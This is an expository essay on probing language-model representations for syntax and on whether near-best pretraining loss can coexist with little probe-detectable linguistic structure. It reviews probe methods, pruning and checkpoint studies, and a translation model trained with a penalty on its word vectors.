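# Can a language model reach near-best pretraining loss while its representations hold little linguistic structure that probes can find?

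## Pretraining loss, probes and what a probing score measures

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, or to word fragments called tokens, given some surrounding text. Developers train it by adjusting its weights until the tokens that actually occur in a large body of writing receive high probability. This training uses no labels for nouns or subjects, yet researchers have recovered parts of speech, phrase types and whole parse trees from the vectors of numbers that the network computes when making a prediction. They do this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on those vectors using text that linguists have annotated by hand.

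One possible explanation for why a network predicts well is that it has learned the grammar. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) named this idea in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* and tried to refute it. Testing it takes two measurements, a prediction loss and a probing score. The loss is clearly defined, but the probing score is much harder to interpret, and a good part of the dispute is about what it measures.

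### Cross-entropy and its floor

The pretraining loss is the average cross-entropy between a model's predictions and the actual text. For N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log q(wᵢ | cᵢ)

where wᵢ is the token that occurred, cᵢ is its context, and q is the probability the model gave to that token. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give bits.

The common training tasks differ mainly in the context the model uses. A next-token model predicts each token from all the text to its left. A masked model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. A translation model predicts each word from the whole source sentence and the translation so far. Losses from different tasks, corpora or vocabularies are not on the same scale, and Nikoulina and colleagues warn against comparing the losses of their translation model with those of their masked model.

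Suppose that in some language the words "She poured the" precede "tea" half the time, "coffee" a quarter of the time and "milk" a quarter of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities pays 1 bit whenever "tea" comes and 2 bits otherwise, so its average loss is 1.5 bits. An overconfident model that puts 0.8 on "tea" and 0.1 on each of the others pays 0.32 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, 1.82 on average. No model can get below 1.5, because the next word really is open. In general,

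cross-entropy = entropy of the text + KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones and is zero only when they coincide. The floor in the example is 1.5 bits and the overconfident model's excess loss is 0.32.

Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so nobody knows any model's exact excess loss on it. Researchers can calculate excess loss for artificial languages whose rules they wrote themselves. For English they can only compare models, so "near-best" here means an excess loss that is small relative to the differences between ordinary trained models of the same kind. Excess loss is also averaged over tokens. If a model's loss is one bit too high on one token in a hundred and optimal on the rest, its excess loss is only 0.01 bits per token. A model could therefore lack a piece of grammar that only helps with rare tokens while barely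 increasing its average loss.

### Representations, encoders and decoders

A network first replaces each token with a vector. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word one static vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a savings bank. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, counts this among the main limits of such systems, along with their disregard for word order. Newer models pass the vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from other positions, so the vector for "bank" depends on its sentence. Researchers call the result a contextual vector, and they usually number the layers from 0, the uncontextual input. An output head turns the top layer's vector into probabilities over the vocabulary.

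Much of the early probing literature used three models from 2017 and 2018. ELMo is a language model with two recurrent layers, which read a sentence word by word in both directions. BERT is a masked model with 12 or 24 Transformer layers, in which every position can draw on every other; RoBERTa is a later variant of it. CoVe comes from a translation system whose encoder reads an English sentence and whose decoder writes the German translation. The loss is computed only at the decoder's output, while CoVe's word vectors are the encoder's top layer joined to a fixed set of GloVe vectors. So CoVe's loss and probing score come from different parts of the system, unlike BERT's, and part of the probe's input never changes in training.

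### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) designed a suite of tests called edge probing in *What Do You Learn from Context?*. In one of their examples, the experimenter runs the frozen model over the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand" and keeps one vector per token. To test phrase types, the experimenter marks the span "is a global brand" and gives the probe only the vectors inside it. A pooling step condenses these vectors into one, and a small two-layer network turns that into a separate yes-or-no probability for each possible label. Training raises the probability of "verb phrase" by changing only the weights of the pooling step and the small network. For tasks about relations, the probe receives two spans and has to label the relation between them. For example, in a sentence saying that the atmosphere is always fun, it has to label "Atmosphere"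 as the subject of "fun".

The score is F1 on held-out text. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of predicted labels that are right) and recall (the fraction of right labels that the probe predicted). The annotators mark the spans, so the probe only has to label them.

Probes can score high even without context. Using only CoVe's static GloVe vectors, which don't depend on the surrounding sentence, the probe scored 85.7 on parts of speech and 56.1 on constituents (phrases). With the full CoVe vectors, it scored 94.0 and 81.6. For the larger BERT model, the scores were 88.1 and 69.0 from the input layer, and 96.9 and 87.0 from the whole network. A part-of-speech score in the high eighties therefore requires only information about individual words. Constituent labelling leaves much more room for context to improve the score.

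Much of that context comes from nearby words. Tenney and colleagues found that adding a simple filter that saw one word to either side to ELMo's uncontextual vectors closed 72% of the gap between those vectors and full ELMo, averaged over tasks. With two words to either side, the filtered vectors matched ELMo on constituents. ELMo's advantage appeared over longer distances. On dependency labels, it scored only 7 points lower for words eight tokens further apart than adjacent words, while the filtered vectors' score fell quickly with distance.

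### The structural probe

An edge probe receives part of a syntax tree and predicts its label. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests whether the geometry of the word vectors encodes the whole unlabeled tree.

Take "The old dog chased a cat". Its dependency tree has five edges: dog–The, dog–old, chased–dog, chased–cat and cat–a. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, so "The" and "cat" are three apart in the tree although they stand five places apart in the sentence. The probe is a single matrix B, and its predicted distance between words i and j is

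d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the frozen vectors. Training adjusts B until these numbers match the tree distances as closely as possible for all pairs of words in a parsed corpus.

On a new sentence, the experimenter computes the distance between every pair of words and builds the minimum spanning tree, for example by linking the closest pair first, then the next closest, and skipping any link that would close a loop, until every word is connected. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true edges that appear in that tree. If the probe on the dog sentence returned The–dog, old–dog, dog–chased, chased–a and a–cat, four of the five would be right and the UUAS would be 80%. Joining each word to its neighbour, without using a model, gives The–old, old–dog, dog–chased, chased–a and a–cat. Three of those are right, so the UUAS is 60%.

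On real newspaper sentences the neighbour rule does a little worse than that, but it remains a serious competitor. Hewitt and Manning report these scores on the Penn Treebank, a parsed corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text:

| What the tree comes from | UUAS |
|---|---|
| ELMo layer 0, no context | 26.8 |
| Linear chain, each word joined to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo layer 0, averaged over the sentence with weights that halve at each step | 51.7 |
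| ELMo layer 0 passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 |

A UUAS score is "mediocre" only relative to the others in this table. A score of 65 is five points above that of a network whose context layer has random weights and more than seventeen below that of BERT-large, so it should not be read as two thirds of English grammar. Static vectors score below even the linear chain because they contain no information about word order. Scores also depend on the corpus. On web text from the Universal Dependencies project, Nikoulina and colleagues measured 72.6 for their CoVe and 71.9 for their RoBERTa before altering either model.

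A network can also score low even though it holds the structure. Hewitt and Manning call their test "extremely strict" because it requires a single linear map that puts every pair of words at the right distance. A network might hold the same tree in another arrangement and score badly, and they expected a deep network trained as a probe to parse better than their linear one.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) applied the same probe to BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probe still recovered far more edges than the linear chain did, but it favoured words that are close together. In simple controlled sentences, a gap of three words between subject and verb cut accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For words ten levels down in a tree, the trained probe did no better than raw distances between the model's vectors. An average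 UUAS therefore comes largely from short, shallow links.

### What the vectors hold and what the probe learns

A probe is itself a trained model, so some of its success may be its own. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, put this in one line. Write T for the labels and R for the vectors. Then

probe loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

Here H(T) is the entropy of the labels, which is fixed by the corpus. I(T; R) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vectors reduces uncertainty about the labels. The KL term is the probe's own error, the distance between its predictions and the best possible predictions from those vectors. A low loss may come from informative vectors or from a probe that has learned its task well, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

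In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking probes with a control task in which every word type gets a random tag, so that "dog" might always carry tag 31 and "ran" always tag 4. Linguistic regularities don't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer had almost the same accuracy on the real tags, 97.3, but scored 92.8 on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5.

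The check can also reverse a ranking. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A half-point gap between two sets of vectors may therefore not reflect a difference in syntax.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, changed the measure instead of adding a control. They count the bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the vectors. In their online coding method, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next portion, up to 0.2% of the data. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat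 this in growing steps until all the labels are sent. The transmission takes fewer bits if the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples than if it has to memorise the labels.

On ELMo's layer 0, probes predicted the control task's random tags more accurately than the real parts of speech, 96.3% against 93.7%. Description length put the two tasks in the right order, because the code for the random tags was much longer, 302 kilobits against 173. It also separated trained networks from untrained ones. On constituents, probe accuracy was 86.4% for ELMo's trained first layer and 77.6% for a randomised version, while the code for the randomised version was nearly twice as long, 1,081 kilobits against 570.

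Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew nearly the opposite lesson. If the aim is to estimate I(T; R), the best probe is the most accurate one, however large, because its estimate has the smallest error. But they also questioned that aim, showing that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does. Processing a sentence can't add information about its labels, and it loses none if no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, because the sentence could then in principle be recovered from them. With continuous vectors, that condition almost certainly holds. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a randomly initialised network.

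Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on fastText left 0.39 bits unexplained and the best probe on BERT left 0.23, a gain of 4.4% of the entropy. For dependency labels the gain was 12.2%. In Basque, BERT did worse than fastText on parts of speech, with a gain of −2.0%, which the theory rules out for perfect probes. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to training probes on limited data, and concluded that the field needed a definition of how easily information can be extracted. Description length is one candidate. Zhu and Rudzicz accept the mathematics but defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between vectors that encode linguistic structure and a probe that learns the task itself. They also report that selectivity and Pimentel's gain measure largely identify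 the same probes as good. However, the rank correlations between the two measures were only 0.09 to 0.16 in three languages, about as low as those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion.

Even a modest, selective probe may be using neighbouring words rather than grammar. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained a probe to predict a word's neighbours from its BERT vector alone, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. At the best layers, it predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time, compared with about 12% and 11% at the uncontextual layer. A probe that can detect that the previous word was "the" has most of the information it needs to guess "noun". Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of the usual baselines can rule out this "context-only hypothesis", that probes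 learn only from the neighbouring words encoded in a vector.

Their finding matters for the link between loss and probing score. A model needs information about neighbouring words to predict a word, whether or not it represents syntax trees. Loss and probing score could therefore be correlated because both depend on how well the vectors encode the surrounding words.

A probe can also use meaning as a shortcut, since words like "dog" and "chased" go together in the world as well as in the parse. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on ordinary English, then tested them on sentences with the same parse trees but with many words replaced by well-formed nonsense, such as "I povicated your briticists". Scores from a parser-like probe fell by 15.4 UUAS points on average over BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. On the structural probe, which they scored by the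 correlation between true and predicted tree distances, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53%.

It is easy to read too much into this drop. With the parser-like probe, BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points on nonsense, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that the fault may lie with the probes, which were trained only on real words. The 2025 results of Diego-Simón and colleagues also point the other way, since a word's predictability in context made little difference to whether the structural probe placed it correctly. The two findings can both be true, because an unexpected real word is a milder test than an invented one.

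When an untrained network scores close to a trained one on a probing test, part of the reason is that the probe can label many test items by memorising the training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that looking up items from the training data was enough to label 98% of the part-of-speech test items and 45% of the constituent test items in OntoNotes, the corpus used for much of edge probing. When they removed such items from the constituent test, a one-hidden-layer probe on BERT lost 10.8% of its accuracy, and the same probe on a randomly initialised BERT lost 18.9%.

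### Three readings of "little linguistic structure"

These disputes leave the phrase "little linguistic structure" with at least three meanings, and they are far apart.

A low score on one probe is the weakest evidence that a model's representations hold little linguistic structure. The syntax tree may be missing, or it may be encoded in a form this probe cannot use. A linear probe, for example, would miss a tree that no single linear map can recover. How low the score is also matters. Scoring ten points below a comparable model is a different finding from scoring no better than static word vectors or an untrained network.

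In a stronger sense, "little linguistic structure that probes can find" means that many kinds of probe need a lot of data or capacity to extract the information. Description length measures this difficulty directly. Ease of extraction is probably the closest to what people mean when they say a model "has" grammar, and it comes in degrees.

The strongest definition is zero mutual information, I(T; R) = 0, which means that no probe of any size can do better than guessing from the overall label frequencies. Nikoulina and colleagues use this definition in their mathematical argument. Hardly any network meets it unless someone removes the information on purpose, since by Pimentel's reasoning even random weights preserve the sentence. Probes on Voita and Titov's randomised ELMo still reached 95.7% accuracy on parts of speech.

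An experiment that shows structure to be scarce in the weakest sense does not contradict a theorem about the strongest.

### The rediscovery hypothesis

Nikoulina and colleagues hypothesized that the patterns a language model finds while learning to predict correspond to the regularities linguists have described. They asked whether a model needs linguistic knowledge to perform well or could reach the same loss without it. For their experiments, they defined the amount of linguistic knowledge as a probe's score. To look for models that perform well without this knowledge, they deleted weights from trained models, probed models partway through training, and trained a translation model to disturb its own word vectors. They concluded overall that they had failed to reject the hypothesis.

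Two claims could challenge the hypothesis, and they need different evidence. The first is that loss does not determine the probing score. A single well-matched pair of models with equal loss and different scores would establish this, but the hypothesis could survive because the lower-scoring model may still hold plenty of structure. The second claim, which would refute the hypothesis, is that a model can reach near-best loss with almost no structure. Establishing it requires a model whose excess loss is small for its kind and whose scores fall to the level of static or untrained vectors on several probes, and preferably in description length too. The loss must also depend on the vectors that the probe reads. If a decoder can compensate for damage to an encoder, or if the static half of a joined vector keeps the score up, the loss and the score describe different things. Tests of output alone,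 such as the BLiMP benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, do not settle the question because they do not examine the vectors.

Nikoulina and colleagues respond to the objections to probing by asking only whether one vector contains more grammar than another, not how much it contains. They argue that if the vectors have the same size and the probes have the same capacity, the probe's own contribution should cancel out of the comparison. They also cite earlier work in which edge probing and description length showed the same trends. Their argument is reasonable for large differences but less safe for small ones, because Hewitt and Liang's two ELMo layers also had the same size and the same probe, yet the layers ranked in opposite orders by accuracy and by selectivity.

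## Pruned models and training checkpoints: how score and loss move within one architecture

To compare probing scores on equal terms, Nikoulina and colleagues made one model predict better or worse without rebuilding it. They pruned it, which means deleting weights, and used checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

Pruning also let them test whether the grammar that probes find sits in surplus weights, since large networks have more weights than they need for prediction. If so, deleting the surplus would lower the probing score without changing the loss.

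### Lottery-ticket pruning

In 2019 Frankle and Carbin proposed that a randomly initialised network contains much smaller networks that could learn the same task equally well on their own. They called this the lottery ticket hypothesis. Their recipe for finding such a "winning ticket" has five steps:

1. Give the network random starting weights θ₀ and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the p% of weights with the smallest absolute values. A mask m records a 0 for each deleted weight and a 1 for each survivor.
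4. Set the surviving weights back to their values in θ₀.
5. Train the thinned network f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), where multiplying by m holds the deleted weights at zero.

The experimenter can repeat this loop many times. Pruning 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves 41% of the original weights after four rounds. Because of the reset in step 4, each pruned network learns its task afresh with fewer weights. A stable probing score therefore means that the smaller network learned the structure again during its own training.

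Nikoulina and colleagues applied the method to three models trained on English text. They trained SGNS, a version of word2vec, on the first 100 megabytes of a Wikipedia dump. They trained CoVe's two-layer recurrent encoder on an English–German translation corpus, and a small six-layer RoBERTa on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They pruned SGNS and CoVe over successive rounds, but did not prune CoVe's fixed GloVe vectors. For RoBERTa, they pruned just once at each of many rates up to 70%, which let them run the trainings in parallel.

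For the two contextual models they used edge probes for parts of speech, constituents and named entities (names of people, places and so on), together with the structural probe. Before pruning, the scores were:

| Model | Named entities (F1) | Parts of speech (F1) | Constituents (F1) | Structural probe (UUAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 92.1 | 93.6 | 80.8 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa | 93.2 | 95.1 | 80.8 | 71.9 |

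SGNS needed different tests. One compares the similarity of two word vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are, and the unpruned model reached a rank correlation of 0.716. The other measures accuracy on analogies such as "king − man + woman = queen", and the unpruned model scored 33.2%.

Pruning could remove about 60% of the weights in all three models, and 80% in SGNS, without significantly harming their loss on held-out text. Heavier pruning raised the loss and lowered most probing scores, with constituent scores falling steeply and part-of-speech scores slowly. Nikoulina and colleagues conclude that a small model is enough for part-of-speech tagging, the easier task, while phrases and parse trees need a bigger one. Part-of-speech scores also have less room to fall, because a probe on static vectors alone already scores in the high eighties. In CoVe they barely moved, which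 the researchers attribute to the unpruned GloVe vectors in the probe's input.

These results are evidence against the idea that grammar is a by-product of excess capacity. If it were, the scores should have dropped during the first 60% of pruning, before the loss did. This is not a very strict test, though, because pruning removes capacity without controlling how the network uses the rest, and 40% of an oversized network may still have plenty of room for things that prediction doesn't need.

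A breakdown by word frequency shows how much the probe contributes to a stable score. Part-of-speech accuracy fell most for tokens that were rare in the pretraining text. Pruning might damage the vectors of rare tokens first, or it might damage all vectors while the probe compensates on tokens whose labels were common in its training. To tell these apart, Nikoulina and colleagues also sorted the tokens by their frequency in the probe's training data. Accuracy stayed nearly constant up to a pruning rate of 40% for tokens common in that data, even those rare in pretraining, but fell more for tokens rare in that data, even those common in pretraining. Tokens rare in both did not do clearly worse than those rare only in the probe's data until pruning reached 70%.

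So the damage was probably general, and the probe compensated for part of it. This weakens the argument that a probe's own contribution cancels out when two models have vectors of the same size. If the probe compensates more for a damaged model than for an intact one, the measured drop is smaller than the real one.

### The missing correlation at low loss

The correlation between loss and score held over CoVe's whole range of losses but disappeared among its better models. For each probing task, Nikoulina and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models at the low-loss end,

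Δs = α + β·ℓ + ε

where ℓ is a pruned model's loss, Δs is the change in its probing score relative to the unpruned model, and ε is noise. If better prediction goes with more grammar, β should be negative. The p-values for the hypothesis that β is zero were 0.725 for named entities, 0.306 for parts of speech, 0.184 for constituents and 0.160 for the structural probe. None is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

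They then repeated the constituent test with Voita and Titov's description length. Codelengths were indistinguishable across models with cross-entropies from about 1.9 to 2.5, an even wider group than in the first test. If those values are in nats, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) ranges from about 7 to 12. By that measure the best of these models predicts far better than the worst, yet phrase types are equally easy for a probe to learn from either.

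Nikoulina and colleagues attribute the flat stretch to redundancy. They argue that a decent CoVe model holds just enough information for the probe to do its best, and that the best CoVe models hold more than the probe can use. This explanation fits the F1 scores, which have a ceiling, better than it fits the codelengths. A probe that can draw on several copies of a cue should be able to learn from fewer examples, so the codelengths should have kept falling after F1 stopped rising, but they did not. A simpler possibility is that the better models had improved at something other than English phrase structure, such as choosing German words.

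A non-significant slope doesn't show that loss and score are unrelated, however. The standard error of a fitted slope is roughly

σ / (s√n)

where σ is the scatter of the scores around the line, s is the spread of the losses and n is the number of models. Zooming in on the best models shrinks both s and n, which makes a real slope harder to detect. With ten models, for example, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and the test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about seven times in ten. Nikoulina and colleagues give p-values without confidence intervals, so we can't tell how steep a relation their data would still allow. The two lowest p-values belong to constituents and the structural probe, where context adds most to the score, and that is at least compatible with a weak relation that more models would have revealed.

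Even if the slope is zero, the models in the flat stretch all score close to the unpruned CoVe, though their losses differ. They therefore can't support either of the two challenges to the rediscovery hypothesis.

The paper interprets its results somewhat unevenly. It calls the overall correlation "strong evidence in favor of the rediscovery hypothesis", but says that the lack of one among the better CoVe models "only questions the probing methodology". If probing is good enough for a correlation to support the hypothesis, a missing correlation should count a little against it. A fair reading is that loss predicts the score when models differ a lot in quality, and that the pruning data provide little evidence about models that are all near the best.

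### Probing scores over the course of training

Comparing training checkpoints is a second way to vary the loss, and it doesn't require removing any weights. Nikoulina and colleagues saved RoBERTa at intervals during training and probed each copy. Scores for parts of speech, constituents and parse trees peaked after 30 to 60 epochs (passes through the training text). Scores for named entities and semantic roles (who did what to whom) kept improving. The best checkpoint came at around epoch 450, so the model kept getting better at prediction long after its scores on the syntactic probes had stopped rising.

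Those results come from one small model trained many times over on the same text. Newer studies use open model suites with published training checkpoints, and they mostly confirm the early rise and the plateau. The most thorough is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers five sizes of the next-token model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds per size. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens. The probes draw on a learned mixture of all layers, so a score cannot drop merely because information has moved from one layer to another. F1 for parts of speech and dependencies began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 (about 7% of the way through training) and then held steady in all but the smallest models. Codelengths followed the same pattern, which suggests that the plateau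 isn't just a ceiling on F1.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked linear probes across 19 checkpoints of the Pythia models with 410 million and one billion weights. They scored the probes by selectivity, using Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Scores usually rose throughout training, fastest at the start, with no early peak followed by a fall. For a word's depth in the parse tree and its distance from the word it depends on, selectivity rose steadily but was negative at every checkpoint, because the probes learned random word labels more accurately than the real ones. A respectable language model can thus have negative selectivity on two syntactic tasks, partly because word identity is so easy to read from its vectors.

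Probing accuracy for inflection, such as plural and past-tense forms, levels off even sooner. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed checkpoints of two larger models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, the second from another open suite. Accuracy on inflection was already high at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly. Accuracy at identifying a form's dictionary word ("walk" for "walked") was highest early and tended to decline with more training. A probing score can therefore fall while a model trains normally, although this score measures word identity, not grammar.

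The plateau can come later or lower with a harder test. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B to tell well-formed sentences from versions with a local error, such as "She handed finished the report". Accuracy averaged over layers didn't pass 70% until step 6,000 and was only 77.4% at step 36,000. A probe for positive and negative sentiment passed 70% at step 2,000. Nikoulina's team found the opposite order, with syntax first and meaning later. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that one word like "terrible" is enough to identify a sentence's sentiment, but no single word shows that the order is scrambled.

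The loss also falls fastest early in training. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* that the perplexity of Pythia-410M dropped sharply during its early steps. Score and loss therefore make much of their early improvement together. Later, the loss falls slowly while the syntactic scores stay flat, which resembles the flat stretch in CoVe. As with CoVe, this has limited bearing on the hypothesis, because the late checkpoints have a better loss and a syntactic score as high as before.

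The smallest Pythia models come closer to an exception. Late in training, the scores and codelengths of the 14-million-weight model could get worse. But van der Wal and colleagues also saw the smaller models become less accurate on downstream tasks such as science questions, which they connect to saturation, a problem in which vectors with few dimensions work poorly with a large vocabulary. Because these models deteriorate in several ways at once, they are poor evidence that a model can predict well without linguistic structure.

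Grammatical accuracy also declines slightly late in training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject–verb agreement in ten seeds of Pythia-410M. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred singular continuations, whatever the subject. Their median accuracy was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training. Over the same period, the set of neurons responsible for agreement shrank. These results describe the model's output rather than what a probe can read, but they fit with a probing result from Wang and colleagues. In the same model, a probe's ability to tell whether the coming verb should be singular or plural rose fastest around step 300, while accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs rose fastest around step 1,400. The probe could read the information before the model's predictions reflected it, which is the opposite of a model predicting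 well without readable structure.

### What continues after the plateau

A probe's score may stay flat while the model's vectors keep changing. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares features, which are recurring, interpretable patterns of activity, across checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo. Early features mainly respond to suffixes and irregular plurals, and later ones to more abstract grammatical functions. A probe might reach the same accuracy using either kind.

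Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that perplexity "does not correlate closely" with structural information. They took pairs of sentences such as "She can swim" and "Can she swim?", averaged the final-layer vectors in each sentence, and measured the distance between the averages. This distance grew throughout training and jumped near step 64,000, long after the steep fall in perplexity. It is a doubtful measure of syntax, because it also grows if all the vectors get longer. Reblitz-Richardson had the same problem when measuring how much noise a probe for moral content could tolerate. Most of the apparent change in tolerance long after the probe's accuracy had levelled off vanished after correcting for the size of the activations. Chen and colleagues also write that their distance tracks gains in next-word prediction better than gains in reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with their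 claim about perplexity.

The gradient of the loss gives better evidence about the plateau, because it shows which small changes to a vector would affect prediction most. Wang and colleagues computed how much of the squared gradient lies in the directions that a probe uses, relative to random directions, and subtracted the same quantity for a control probe. For parts of speech, the result was positive in every layer at every checkpoint from step 64 onward, in both models. For dependency labels, it was positive in 97% of cases in the larger model and 91% in the smaller. Both measures peaked early and then declined without reaching zero. The loss therefore stays sensitive to these directions after the scores have levelled off. Wang and colleagues caution that this geometric result does not prove that the model relies on the information.

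### Models that ordinary training reaches

Pruning and early stopping both vary the loss, but neither pushes a model toward a different way of predicting well. Every pruned network starts from weights in θ₀ and minimises the same loss on the same text as the full network, and every checkpoint lies on the path to the finished model. If some set of weights combined near-best loss with little grammar that probes could find, but training seldom led there, neither method would be likely to find it.

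Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten runs at each model size with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data. Probing scores followed much the same course across runs. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to end often, by chance, in a solution with little structure that probes can find, at least for small Pythia models, but we can't tell from these runs whether such solutions exist.

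The correlation between loss and score also can't show that one depends on the other. Heavy pruning and early stopping make a network worse at nearly everything, so almost any information about the context will become harder to read as the loss rises. The Pythia vectors carry plain word statistics too. Wang and colleagues report that, at the end of training, linear probes on the one-billion-parameter model explained 82% of the variance in how probable a token is given the one before it. Under the context-only hypothesis, such information could produce the correlation by itself. Separating loss from structure requires a different training objective, one that deliberately reduces the structure while holding the loss nearly constant.

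## A translation model trained to disturb its own word vectors

Nikoulina and colleagues tried an objective of this kind on CoVe, their English–German translation model. They added a penalty on the encoder's word vectors while the model kept learning to translate. In an appendix, they report that this can produce a "near-to-best LM [language model] with a mediocre probing score". No other result in their paper comes as close to contradicting the rediscovery hypothesis, yet they mention the experiment only in a footnote in the main text and omit it from the conclusion. The penalty's formula also implies a different effect from the one its random targets suggest.

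### The model and the combined objective

CoVe's encoder is a two-layer bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM). It produces one vector per English word, and Nikoulina's team set its size to 600.

The decoder writes the German sentence one word at a time. At each step, it compares its current state with the vector of every word in the English sentence, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and averages the English vectors using those weights. This is called attention. The decoder then uses the average and its state to compute a probability for every word in the German vocabulary.

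CoVe was trained on about 210,000 sentence pairs from transcribed TED talks, according to Tezekbayev's 2022 master's thesis on the same project. Training stopped when validation perplexity had not improved for three checks in a row, or after 100,000 steps.

Ordinary CoVe training lowers only the translation loss, the cross-entropy of the correct German words. The experiment lowers a sum instead:

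L = L_translation + α · L_penalty

The weight α controls how much the penalty counts. At zero the model is an ordinary CoVe, and at high values training can sacrifice some translation accuracy to lower the penalty. The losses Nikoulina's team report exclude the penalty, so they measure only translation.

The penalty compares each word with its neighbours up to five places away on either side:

L_penalty = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(w · cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) + b − rᵢⱼ)²]

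Here n is the number of words in the sentence and hᵢ is the encoder's vector for word i. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and w and b rescale and shift the cosine. The target rᵢⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and E is the average over such numbers.

Only words with at least five others on each side serve as the centre word i. A sentence therefore needs at least 11 words to incur any penalty, so "The old dog chased a cat" incurs none. In a 15-word sentence, the middle five words are centres, with ten neighbours each. The formula never compares words six or more places apart.

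### Equal cosines instead of random ones

Random targets suggest that training makes the similarities between neighbouring words random. The formula implies something else. Write y for w · cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) + b. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so

E[(y − r)²] = (y − 1/2)² + 1/12

Changing the vectors cannot reduce the 1/12, but the other term is lowest when y is exactly 1/2. Similarly, if guesses at a die roll are scored by squared error, the best guess is 3.5 every time, and random guesses do worse. With w = 1 and b = 0, two neighbours with a cosine of 0.9 add 0.243 to the sum, while two with a cosine of 0.5 add the minimum, 0.083. Cosines scattered evenly between 0 and 1 would add 0.167 on average, twice the minimum.

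For a fixed w other than zero, the penalty therefore pushes all the cosines between nearby words towards a single value. If they all reached it, a verb's vector would make the same angle with its subject's vector as with that of an unrelated article two places away. The angles would lose all information about the tree, but also about which words are adjacent and which have related meanings.

If training can change w, it can lower the penalty more easily by setting w = 0 and b = 1/2, which makes y equal to 1/2 for every pair, whatever the vectors are. The penalty then reaches its minimum without any change to the encoder, and translation doesn't suffer because it doesn't use w or b. The paper doesn't say whether training adjusts w and b, though calling them "regression coefficients" suggests that it does.

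In adversarial training, a second model usually learns to extract some information while the encoder learns to prevent it. Here the regression and the encoder both lower the same sum, so nothing keeps w away from zero. The penalty's effect on each vector is proportional to w, so it shrinks to zero as w does. The reported probing scores fell, so w probably did not collapse early. Nikoulina's team may have kept it fixed, or the cosines may have evened out before w shrank much.

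The formula is also unclear on two smaller points. It averages over the random targets, which corresponds to drawing new ones at every training step. If the code instead drew one number per word pair and kept it, the model could fit those numbers, and training really would scramble the vectors. The condition on the inner sum, j ≠ 0, is probably a slip for j ≠ i. As printed, it also pairs each word with itself. With a trained, non-zero w, the penalty would then be lowest only if all nearby vectors pointed in the same direction.

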